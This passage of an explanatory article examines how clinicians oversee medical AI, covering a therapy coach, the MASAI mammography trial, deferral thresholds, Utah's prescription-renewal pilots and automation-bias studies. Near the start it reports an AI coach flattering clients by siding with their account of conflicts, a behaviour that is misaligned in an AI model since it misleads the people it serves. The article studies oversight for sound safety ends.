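Clinicians' reviews led to at least two changes. In one, the company adjusted the safety system's thresholds after reviewers found that it was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services. Scult and colleagues report that this reduced false alarms without making the system worse at detecting real danger, but they don't say how many crises it misses, which is harder to find out.

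The clinicians also noticed that the coach flattered clients who described conflicts with other people. It tended to accept the client's account and rarely helped them consider their own part in the dispute. This happened because the coach favored the client's side more as its memory of the conversation included more of that side. The coach scored better on avoiding flattery after the company reduced the amount of earlier conversation available to it.

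A therapist who approved replies one at a time might well have missed this. If Denise complains about her supervisor, a reply that takes her side looks kind, and the therapist has no obvious reason to block it. The problem becomes clear only after somebody has read many such replies. Reviewing whole conversations therefore has a real advantage, but it doesn't help the clients whom the coach had already encouraged in a quarrel.

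Most of this evidence comes from Grow Therapy. Three of the five authors work for the company, one advises it, and one is collaborating with it on research. They report that clients' language became more positive or hopeful in 62% of conversations, but the measurement was automated and there was no comparison group. The account is more useful as a description of how to organise oversight than as proof that the coach is safe or effective.

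### One radiologist or two

The best evidence for directing human attention in this way comes from breast screening, where researchers can later find out which women had cancer. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI score determined whether one or two radiologists read a scan.

The trial reported by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the usual double reading. The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with a score below 10, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans with higher scores, and the radiologists turned on these marks after looking at the scan themselves.

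Only 7.2% of scans in the AI group went to two radiologists. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in that group but found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 in the other group. The false-positive rate was about the same in both groups.

A screening programme can find more cancers without helping anyone if the extra cancers would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round of screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

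| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but that difference could easily be due to chance, since the results are consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Before the trial, the researchers had set an increase of less than 20% as acceptable, so AI-supported screening met that standard. The improvement in sensitivity is more convincing statistically, although it didn't extend to in-situ cancers, which haven't yet spread into surrounding tissue.

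The MASAI trial is good evidence that a screening programme can reserve its second radiologist for the scans most likely to show cancer. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from this change, because the AI's marks on the scans may also have helped the radiologists. It also didn't test screening without radiologists, since at least one read every scan. Their judgement still mattered a great deal. They were told to call back women whose scans were in roughly the highest-risk 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, and they called back only 39% of these women.

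All the women lived in one part of Sweden, and the trial used one AI product and one make of mammography machine. In November, England launched a trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

Cancer registries eventually show which scans radiologists misread. A therapy service would find it difficult to run a trial like MASAI because no comparable registry records errors such as a chatbot encouraging someone to give up on a friend.

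### Choosing the threshold

MASAI's cut-off between 9 and 10 is a deferral threshold, a point on a scale of risk or confidence beyond which software leaves more of the decision to people. A designer can set one by rearranging the formula to find the chance of error at which a check starts to be worth making:

p = (r·G + c + D) ÷ (d·H + r·G)

If there is no delay, this gives 12 ÷ 302 for the prescription renewals, or about 4%. The software can therefore renew a prescription alone when it estimates at least a 96% chance that doing so is safe, and should send the rest to a clinician. Most renewals will be well above that threshold, because on average only 0.5% contain a harmful error. The few below it might involve a new medicine that interacts with the old one.

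For the teenager's antidepressant, the threshold is 12 ÷ 3,002, so a case could skip clinician review only if its chance of a harmful error were below about 0.4%. The average chance is 3%, so few cases are likely to qualify. It would be simpler to send every case to a clinician, which replaces the threshold with a checkpoint.

The software can act with less confidence when waiting for a clinician would harm the patient. If a patient had run out of tablets, and going without them until a clinician was available did 30 units of harm, the software could renew the prescription with only 86% confidence.

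These percentages are useful only if the software's confidence is accurate, and asking a chatbot how sure it is isn't enough to establish that. To check, the designer can take past cases with known outcomes, group them by how confident the software was, and count the errors in each group. If the software was 96% confident about each of 1,000 renewals and 100 of them turned out to be harmful, its real accuracy was 90%, and the designer has to adjust for that.

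Very strict thresholds require a lot of evidence. To be reasonably sure that errors occur in fewer than 0.4% of cases, a designer would need about 750 cases in a row without an error. A small clinic might take years to collect that many first antidepressant prescriptions for teenagers.

Many designers choose their thresholds in other ways. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* describes a study that set its threshold partly by how many women the staff could handle. The researchers scored 114,229 earlier mammograms from the same area and set the threshold to pick out the riskiest tenth. This is practical, but it makes a woman's treatment depend partly on how busy the clinic is. In a Danish study, *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, researchers chose thresholds that made the software's results comparable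 with those of human readers, which works well if those readers are good enough to be the standard.

A system can also have thresholds at both ends of the scale. Vara (2026), a breast-screening software company, describes a system that handles scans automatically when it is very confident and leaves the difficult ones to a radiologist. A "safety net" also identifies scans that are likely to show cancer, in case a radiologist misses the cancer.

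A software update can change which patients a threshold sends to a clinician. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of one breast-screening program on Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. A hospital that installed the update but kept the old threshold would send a different group of women to two radiologists without deciding to. The same could happen at a therapy service when the company behind its language model releases a new version.

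Neither version gave its top score to more than 45% of the interval cancers. Some of those cancers may not have been visible on the scan, but the result illustrates a general problem with deferral. When software refers only low-confidence cases to a clinician, its high-confidence errors go unreviewed. Only a check that selects cases regardless of the software's confidence, such as a random sample, can find those errors.

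### Denise's pathway

Most steps in Denise's pathway don't need a clinician's approval. The table shows one reasonable arrangement, though laws such as the Illinois act would rule out parts of it.

| Step | What the software does | When a clinician is involved |
|---|---|---|
| Referral and questionnaire | Collects her answers and adds up the score | Trigger: an answer that suggests self-harm. Sample: a few referrals chosen at random |
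| Diagnosis and treatment plan | Takes her history and drafts both | Checkpoint: a clinician sees her and decides |
| Sleep schedule | Adjusts her hours each week | Checkpoint: before the first schedule. Trigger: racing thoughts, or less than five hours' sleep a night |
| Coaching between sessions | Replies at once, within limits that clinicians set before launch | Trigger: signs of danger. Sample: flagged conversations and some others at random |
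| First antidepressant | Gathers information about her health and other medicines | Checkpoint: a prescriber decides |
| Routine renewal | Asks about side effects and renews the prescription | Trigger: a new medicine, new symptoms or low confidence. Sample: a few renewals at random |
| Talk of suicide | Immediately sends a message that clinicians wrote in advance, with a crisis number | Trigger: the system calls a person who is on duty |
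| Request for twelve more sessions | Approves it if it meets the plan's rules | Checkpoint: before any refusal on medical grounds. Sample: some approvals |
| Discharge | Plots her scores over time | Checkpoint: her therapist discusses it with her |

Diagnosis needs a checkpoint because a mistake there affects everything that follows. Months of excellent therapy won't help Denise much if her thyroid is the real problem. A mistake in one coaching message usually does much less damage, and Denise can ignore bad advice about how to talk to her supervisor.

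A clinician can make several of these decisions in one appointment. For example, a clinician who is already assessing Denise can ask about past mania and decide whether sleep restriction is safe for her. The extra question takes a minute or two, so c is much lower than if someone had to open her file just to make this decision.

The triggers need more thought than the table suggests, because somebody has to choose a threshold for each one. The threshold for talk of suicide should be very low, since Denise could die if the system misses a crisis, while a false alarm usually takes a few minutes to handle. But if the system calls the duty clinician every time a client says that work is killing them, the clinician will start to answer more slowly, and some clients will stop saying what they feel.

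The case for a checkpoint is least obvious at discharge. Denise has been well for two months, so the software's recommendation that she stop is probably right, and she can refer herself again if she relapses. But her therapist knows her, the decision comes up only once, and being too cautious would mean a session or two that she didn't need.

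## The case for ending case-by-case review once an AI system has proved itself

In the earlier worked example, a clinician who checked every routine prescription renewal would do more harm than good. That result assumed only 0.5% of renewals contained a harmful error, and nobody should take such a rate on trust. People who want to end case-by-case review therefore have to say how a system would prove itself, and many start from how doctors prove themselves.

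### Learning under supervision

A senior doctor checks nearly everything a new doctor does. The checks become rarer as the new doctor proves reliable, and after some years they stop. Few people think patients would be safer if a 50-year-old GP still needed a colleague's signature on each prescription.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the state's medical board, calls the software version of this a "digital residency". Under this model, the FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor its residency, and the licensing division would keep enforcing its rules afterwards.

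In some ways software is easier to supervise than a young doctor. It can log every decision, a tester can run it on thousands of old cases, and a regulator can put it back under full review overnight. But a flaw in the software can affect everyone who uses it, while a doctor with a blind spot harms only their own patients. A company can also replace the model after it has passed, which is a little like sending a different doctor to work under the same licence.

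### The precedent in eye screening

In the United States, software already screens people for diabetic eye disease without case-by-case review. Diabetes can damage the retina before a person notices any change in sight, so people with diabetes need regular eye tests. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff in a primary care office photograph the patient's eyes. If the pictures are good enough, the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months.

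The company had to run a trial before it could sell the device. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and fixed the pass marks in advance, at 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. They compared the software's results with those of a specialist reading centre, which had more detailed images. Among the 819 people with complete results, the software detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly ruled it out in 91% of the others. The FDA has since cleared competing products, including EyeArt in 2020, and the AMA's billing codes have covered autonomous retinal screening since 2021.

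The device missed about one in eight people with the disease, so the FDA didn't require perfection. Some misses are tolerable because the disease usually progresses slowly and the patient should have another test a year later. A specialist examines everyone the software refers, and the device is not meant for people who already have symptoms such as persistent blurred vision.

IDx-DR is a good precedent for letting software work alone, but a weaker one for a supervised period like a medical residency. In the United States, it went into use after passing a test against an independent standard, without a period in which eye doctors approved its results one patient at a time.

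### Doctronic's agreement with Utah

Utah is testing the residency model. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can work with another regulator to temporarily relax a rule for one company. It did so for Doctronic, which offers a free AI health assistant and paid video visits with doctors. Doctronic's AI began renewing prescriptions in January 2026, according to Constantin's *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (2026).

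The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. A renewal has four steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs. If it finds a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a physician.
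3. It asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests the patient should have had.
4. It renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or hands the case to a physician.

The list of about 190 drugs includes blood pressure tablets, contraceptives and common antidepressants such as sertraline. The software may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance, and the company also left out injections. Patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

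The software must escalate any case that exceeds preset thresholds for complexity, contains conflicting information or suggests that the drug is causing complications. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can send a renewal back to one of Doctronic's physicians, and a label shows which renewals came from AI.

Schedule B of the agreement sets out how physicians' review shrinks.

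| Phase | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | A physician checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | The software sends renewals directly, and a physician reviews every decision afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, and the company analyses escalated cases every quarter |

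In the AMA's scheme, that would take Doctronic's software from Level I to Level III, the highest level of autonomy.

Published accounts differ on the threshold. It is 250 patients in the agreement, 250 refills in HLTH (2026), and 250 renewals for each class of drug in JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*. A later change to the contract explains some of the difference. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines must reach 250 separately. This is an improvement, because 250 renewals of blood pressure tablets provide little evidence of how the software handles antidepressants.

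The disagreement over phase two matters more. Schedule B requires physicians to review every decision for 1,000 patients, but HLTH and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* both describe a 10% sample. If each patient had one renewal, physicians would review 100 decisions instead of 1,000.

The agreement also lists things to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the software, without setting pass marks. The state decides when Doctronic may advance and can refuse if the results look poor, but outsiders can't check its decision against a number agreed beforehand.

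A licensed physician's name appears on every renewal, even if that physician never saw the request. The state says the licensing standards for these physicians haven't changed. But in the agreement, the licensing division promises not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber, as long as the physician had no direct contact with the patient. An injured patient can still sue, but the physician's name offers less assurance to anyone who values a licence because a board can take it away.

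### The first five months

Utah published results from the first five months in May 2026. All of them came from phase one, when a physician still approved each renewal. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Applied to 1,000 requests, the published percentages give these figures:

| What the software did | What physicians thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first reviewer agreed | 655 |
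| Recommended renewal | The first reviewer wanted more information, but the second agreed with the software | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither reviewer agreed | 22 |
| Escalated the case | The physician agreed | 193 |
| Escalated the case | The physician thought this overly cautious | 87 |

The first reviewer agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of two reviewers agreed with 97%. In *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, an economist judged the results very reasonable and cited the 97% figure.

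The 91% figure better indicates how the software would do against a single physician. A second physician reviewed a renewal only when the first had objected, so the second opinion could raise the software's score but never lower it. A second reviewer might have questioned some of the 655 approved renewals.

An objection didn't necessarily mean the software had made a dangerous mistake. In the other 9% of cases, the reviewer wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget. The State of Utah adds that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other, and that the disagreements generally involved mild risk. If two competent physicians often differ over a renewal, even very good software will never reach 100% agreement with either of them.

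The 87 unnecessary escalations are a less serious kind of error. They made those patients wait and took some of a physician's time. State officials welcomed the caution in a new system and said they weren't rushing to reduce it. Doctronic's co-chief executive Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That could be sensible, but the software would then be approving renewals it used to send to a physician, and the existing 91% doesn't cover those. A company that changes its threshold should have to prove itself again on those cases.

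These figures come from a small sample, and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. The state has since started an independent review.

### Legion Health's pass marks

Utah's second agreement is narrower and has clearer standards. Legion Health, a virtual psychiatric clinic, will renew maintenance drugs for patients whose depression or anxiety is stable. Denise would be a typical candidate if she had done well on sertraline for a year and wanted the same dose.

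The software can't start a drug or change a dose, and the agreement excludes controlled substances, benzodiazepines (a group of sedatives) and antipsychotics. It must also immediately pass the patient to a clinician if it detects any of these "hard stops", which the Utah Department of Commerce lists in its briefing:

- suicidal thoughts;
- severe side effects;
- signs of mania;
- pregnancy;
- a request for a human review.

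A physician must review each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes out, and Legion passes this stage only if physicians agree with the software more than 98% of the time. Physicians review the next 1,000 requests after the prescriptions go out, and agreement must be above 99%. If Legion passes both stages, only a random sample of requests is reviewed each month.

Doctronic's early results would not have met the first of these standards, whether one uses the 91% or the 97% figure. The comparison is a little unfair, since Doctronic covers far more kinds of drugs and its figures apply only to the renewals it recommended. But it suggests that 98% is a demanding standard for a task on which physicians disagree. A strict standard could also tempt reviewers to approve borderline cases, particularly if the company employs them.

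### How much 250 cases can prove

Even if a physician finds no serious error in Legion's first 250 requests, the true rate of serious errors could still be above zero, because a rare error may not have turned up yet.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1.2%, the chance of seeing none in 250 cases is about 5%. By the usual statistical convention, 250 cases without an error therefore rule out rates above about 1.2%, and 1,250 rule out rates above about 0.24%. Dividing three by the number of cases gives approximately the same figures.

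The same method works when reviewers find a few disagreements. Legion can have at most four in the first 250 cases to keep agreement above 98%, and at most nine in the next 1,000 to keep it above 99%.

| Result of the review | Highest true rate that fits the result |
|---|---|
| No serious errors in 250 cases | 1.2% serious errors |
| No serious errors in 1,250 cases | 0.24% serious errors |
| Four disagreements in 250 cases | 3.6% disagreements |
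| Nine disagreements in 1,000 cases | 1.6% disagreements |

Luck matters a good deal in the first stage. A system that physicians would disagree with 3% of the time in the long run has about a one in eight chance of passing Legion's first test. A system with a long-run disagreement rate of 1%, which should pass, has about a one in nine chance of failing.

Whether 0.24% is low enough depends on the harm and the number of patients. If the software renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year, that rate would mean 240 serious errors. An error that occurs once in 1,000 renewals would happen 100 times a year, and there is nearly a 30% chance that it wouldn't appear in the first 1,250 cases. That might be acceptable if the error led to a mild side effect, but it is harder to accept if the error is renewing an antidepressant for someone who is becoming manic.

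The calculation also assumes that the physician notices every error. If physicians catch only 60% of errors, as in the earlier worked example, a clean record over 1,250 cases rules out only error rates above about 0.4%. The calculation further assumes that the patients in those cases resemble later ones, but the first people to try a new service may be younger, healthier, or more comfortable describing their symptoms in writing than its eventual users.

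Reviewing 1,250 cases is still a defensible requirement. A company that had to review 100,000 first might never finish, and patients would go without whatever benefit the service offers. But a review of 1,250 cases is better suited to finding common mistakes than rare disasters, so monitoring has to continue after the software has passed.

### Agreement and patients' health

Even perfect agreement would show only that the software acts like the physicians who reviewed it. If those physicians routinely renew a drug that patients no longer need, the software can score 100% by doing the same. The software can also lose points for a correct decision if the reviewing physician wrongly disagrees. In Google's study of g-AMIE, overseeing physicians worsened the software's diagnoses more often than they improved them.

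The American College of Physicians similarly argues, in a joint letter to the chair of Utah's medical board, that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently. It adds that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition. Denise might ask only for more sertraline, but a doctor who knows her might see that she has stopped talking about her job. The value of that chance depends on how often doctors take it, which is unclear if they approve renewals between other appointments.

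A better test would follow patients for several months after a renewal. Researchers could compare side effects, hospital visits, relapses and gaps in treatment between people who used the software and similar people who renewed in the ordinary way. Utah plans to collect some information of this kind, and Doctronic must report any harm it learns of. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. It also reported no robust evidence of benefits, because the state had left most of those measurements for later phases.

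### The medical board asks Utah to stop

In a letter of 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state's AI office to suspend the Doctronic programme immediately. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after it began, and feared that the software would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight.

The state refused the next day. Its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal, so the service already met the usual standard of care. Medical specialists had reviewed the plan before launch, and the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. The state also invited the board to review the data and help assess future proposals.

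That was a good answer to the claim that patients were in danger in April. It did less to address the board's main worry, which was that in phases two and three no physician would review the software's prescriptions before they reached the pharmacy. The board's complaint about timing was also reasonable, because a state that wants doctors to trust a digital residency would do well to consult their licensing board before it starts.

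One practical objection was that the software could miss a relevant diagnosis. Suppose Denise takes sertraline, and a hospital diagnosed her with bipolar disorder last month. Sertraline can contribute to mania in people with that condition. The diagnosis would be in her medical record, but Surescripts mainly shows which drugs she has collected. Unless Denise mentioned the diagnosis, the software might renew the sertraline.

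The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), from 6 May, conceded that records are most useful in managing long-term conditions, which is what Doctronic does. But it argued that ordinary renewals often involve little more information. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests without studying recent test results, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of some drugs without asking the prescriber.

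The office decided not to require access to patients' records, because some patients have no regular doctor whose records the software could retrieve. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, and ask those who declined why. This keeps the service open to patients without a regular doctor, but the software may have the least information about patients who decline both.

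The memo was stricter about particular drugs. It proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list and asking patients on blood thinners about bleeding before every refill. Patients on those drugs would also need current laboratory results and regular visits to a physician. The memo also directed Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service disclaiming liability for malpractice. Flecainide has since come off the list, along with butalbital, a sedative used in some headache tablets.

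These changes are some of the best evidence for a staged approach. Critics identified specific risks while physicians were still checking every renewal, and the state tightened the rules. The changes are also a reason for caution about the first version of the agreement, which included drugs that the state later thought too risky, even though experts had reviewed it before launch.

### Where the pilots stand in December 2026

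Fierce Healthcare found that Doctronic was still in phase one seven months into the programme. Its agreement ran until October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the state. Constantin reports that Legion hadn't started by 2 December but planned to launch before the end of the year. The published evidence therefore doesn't yet cover the arrangement supporters ultimately want, in which the software renews prescriptions, most of them without a physician's review.

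Utah has continued to expand the programme anyway. According to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026), it approved three more health pilots in October, and these could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. Nolla Health, a company now in the programme, may diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it, which goes well beyond renewing a doctor's existing prescription.

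The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes tougher conditions for pilots that diagnose and treat than for Doctronic. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. To advance, the software needs at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops across hundreds of cases. A severe injury to a patient sends the whole system back to full review. Separating hard stops from ordinary disagreements is sensible, because missing a pregnancy matters much more than disagreeing about a cream.

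Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, although federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah's model of a digital residency puts an FDA evaluation first, as happened with eye screening, but the prescription pilots appear to have skipped that step.

### Staged authorisation in the UK

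In September 2026, the UK's National Commission recommended a similar approach on a national scale, with regulators authorising AI systems in stages and monitoring them continuously once they are in use. Healthcare Management compared the first stage to the L-plates that learner drivers in Britain must display. The Commission can only advise, so its proposal depends on the regulator and ministers adopting it.

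A national scheme could find rare errors much faster than Utah's, because hospitals across a country could pool enough cases in months, while a single state may take years. The scheme would also need a way to move a product back a stage, since provisional approval is of little use if nobody can withdraw it.

Continuous monitoring can be slow to detect errors if it relies on a small sample. Suppose software renews 2,000 prescriptions a month and makes a harmful error in one of every 500, or four a month. If physicians review a random 10%, they will find one of these errors about every two and a half months, and about ten patients will have received a harmful renewal by then. With a 5% sample, the lowest that Doctronic's agreement allows, finding one would take about five months, and about twenty patients would have been affected. Reports from patients and pharmacists may reveal the problem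 sooner, and a regulator can shorten the wait by having physicians review more of the riskiest renewals.

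## Do clinicians catch the AI's mistakes?

Reviewing a monthly sample of prescription renewals catches a harmful one only if the reviewing physician notices the problem. The earlier formula for a single check assumed that reviewers correct 60% of harmful errors and wrongly overturn 2% of correct outputs. Experiments have found widely varying rates for both, most of them worse than the formula assumed.

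### Rare errors and confident machines

Research on why people miss things began during the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators looking for submarines missed echoes on their screens. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test that imitated the job. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, equal steps. They had to press a key whenever it took a double step, which happened about 24 times an hour at irregular intervals. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that, although the task had not become harder.

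Reviewing the output of good software is even duller. If one renewal in 200 contains a harmful error, a physician who checks one renewal a minute will encounter an error about every three hours and twenty minutes.

The other failure is automation bias, in which even fully alert people defer to a machine too readily. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey traced both automation bias and complacency about machines to how people divide their attention. Language models may make the problem worse because they explain wrong answers as fluently as right ones.

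### Wrong advice from a language model

The most direct way to measure automation bias is to deliberately give physicians wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on language models and how to judge their answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

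Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The study used GPT-4o, now an old model, and fictitious patients.

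*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) allows a closer count of the errors physicians caught than an average score does. In the study, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 exam-style questions alone. They then saw answers from an assistant built on the model Llama-4 Scout, along with the passages it cited, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83% with the assistant's help.

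The assistant also misled physicians. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of them. The study's counts imply another 44 cases in which both were wrong at first, and the physician never reached the right answer in any of those. Physicians ended up with the right answer in 34% of all the cases where the assistant was wrong. They also ended up with a wrong answer in 10% of the cases where the assistant was right, mostly because they kept their own wrong answer.

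Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the cited passages supported the assistant's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one passage seemed to support it. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't vary the citations at random. Still, a passage about the right disease can easily look like proof of the wrong answer, so citations may not make AI easy to check.

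### The physician, the AI and the two together

In several trials, reviewers and the software together did no better than the software alone. In those trials, the reviewers must have either corrected none of the software's errors or changed some of its correct answers.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

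One explanation was that physicians didn't know how to use the model well. In later trials, physicians got more help from the model and the results were better. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a second trial by Goh's team, in which physicians made better decisions about patients' care with GPT-4 but took longer. It also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

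In the dermatology study, the assistant was right in about 88% of decisions, and the physicians who consulted it were right in 83%. They avoided 31 of its errors but were wrong in 67 cases where it was right. The overseeing physicians in Google's g-AMIE study had the same trouble with g-AMIE's diagnoses.

These results don't show that a clinician adds nothing, because a written case contains everything anyone is supposed to use and often suits software well. A therapist who has met Denise thirty times knows things about her that are in no transcript, but can't use them to answer an exam question. The trials are a better guide to tasks where the reviewer has only the information the software had, such as a physician approving a renewal for a stranger.

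### Wrong readings in radiology

Radiologists have more practice than most doctors at working with AI, but they defer to it too. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as giving the clearest estimate of automation bias. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that they believed was from a new AI product, but the product didn't exist. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

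Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

Experience helped more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers looked for weakened, bulging arteries on brain scans. When the AI had raised a false alarm on a scan, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw its alarm. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

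The form of the AI's advice also affects whether clinicians catch its mistakes. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested 101 American radiologists on 20 published cases. Some worked alone, and the others received GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. When the list's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave that diagnosis far more often than the other groups did. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so people stop thinking of other options. The group that saw the reasoning scored 12 points higher than the group without AI, but GPT-4 alone scored higher than every group.

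The table compares the experiments that allow a count on both sides.

| Task and form of AI advice | Wrong AI answers that reviewers didn't adopt | Correct AI answers that they didn't adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatology questions, Llama-4 Scout with citations | 34% | 10% |
| Radiology cases, GPT-4, a single diagnosis | 69–75% | 10–19% |
| Radiology cases, GPT-4, a list of five | 20–37% | 12–25% |
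| Radiology cases, GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | 70% | 6–9% |
| Mammograms, simulated AI | 20–46%, depending on experience | 18–20% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. In the dermatology and mammogram rows, the first column counts only reviewers who reached the right answer. In the GPT-4 row, it counts radiologists who rejected the AI's diagnosis, some of whom may have replaced it with another wrong one. Some reviewers would have made the same mistake without the AI.

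Other studies are more encouraging. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and pathologists lost accuracy by adopting its error in only 12 of those 120. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that when the first reading of a mammogram was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that reading came from AI instead of a person. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as first reader, because the AI raised more false alarms.

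In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, at least five of seven radiologists disagreed with the software 86 times, and they were right 76 of those times. The panel's record is good, but most clinics have only one reviewer.

There is less evidence from ordinary practice. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of AI advice in African primary care, where 67 of 115 actively harmful recommendations reached the final clinical notes, so clinicians kept out about 42%. By contrast, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that specialists copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. Notes from physicians who had its help were almost indistinguishable from other notes, which could mean that the physicians used their own judgement or that they paid the chatbot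 little attention.

Most of the models in these experiments are at least one generation old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but reviewers may find the remaining ones harder to notice because they are rarer and probably more plausible.

### Harmful steps on the way to a right diagnosis

A reviewer who checks only the final diagnosis can miss harm from earlier decisions. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues published an audit in which AI systems worked through 300 cases stage by stage. The cases were 96 cardiology admissions at a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 in the United States and 108 teaching cases. At each stage, the AI was given only the test results and other facts available by then. It had to choose tests and treatments and decide whether the patient could go home. Clinicians then rated the potential harm of each decision in a sample of cases.

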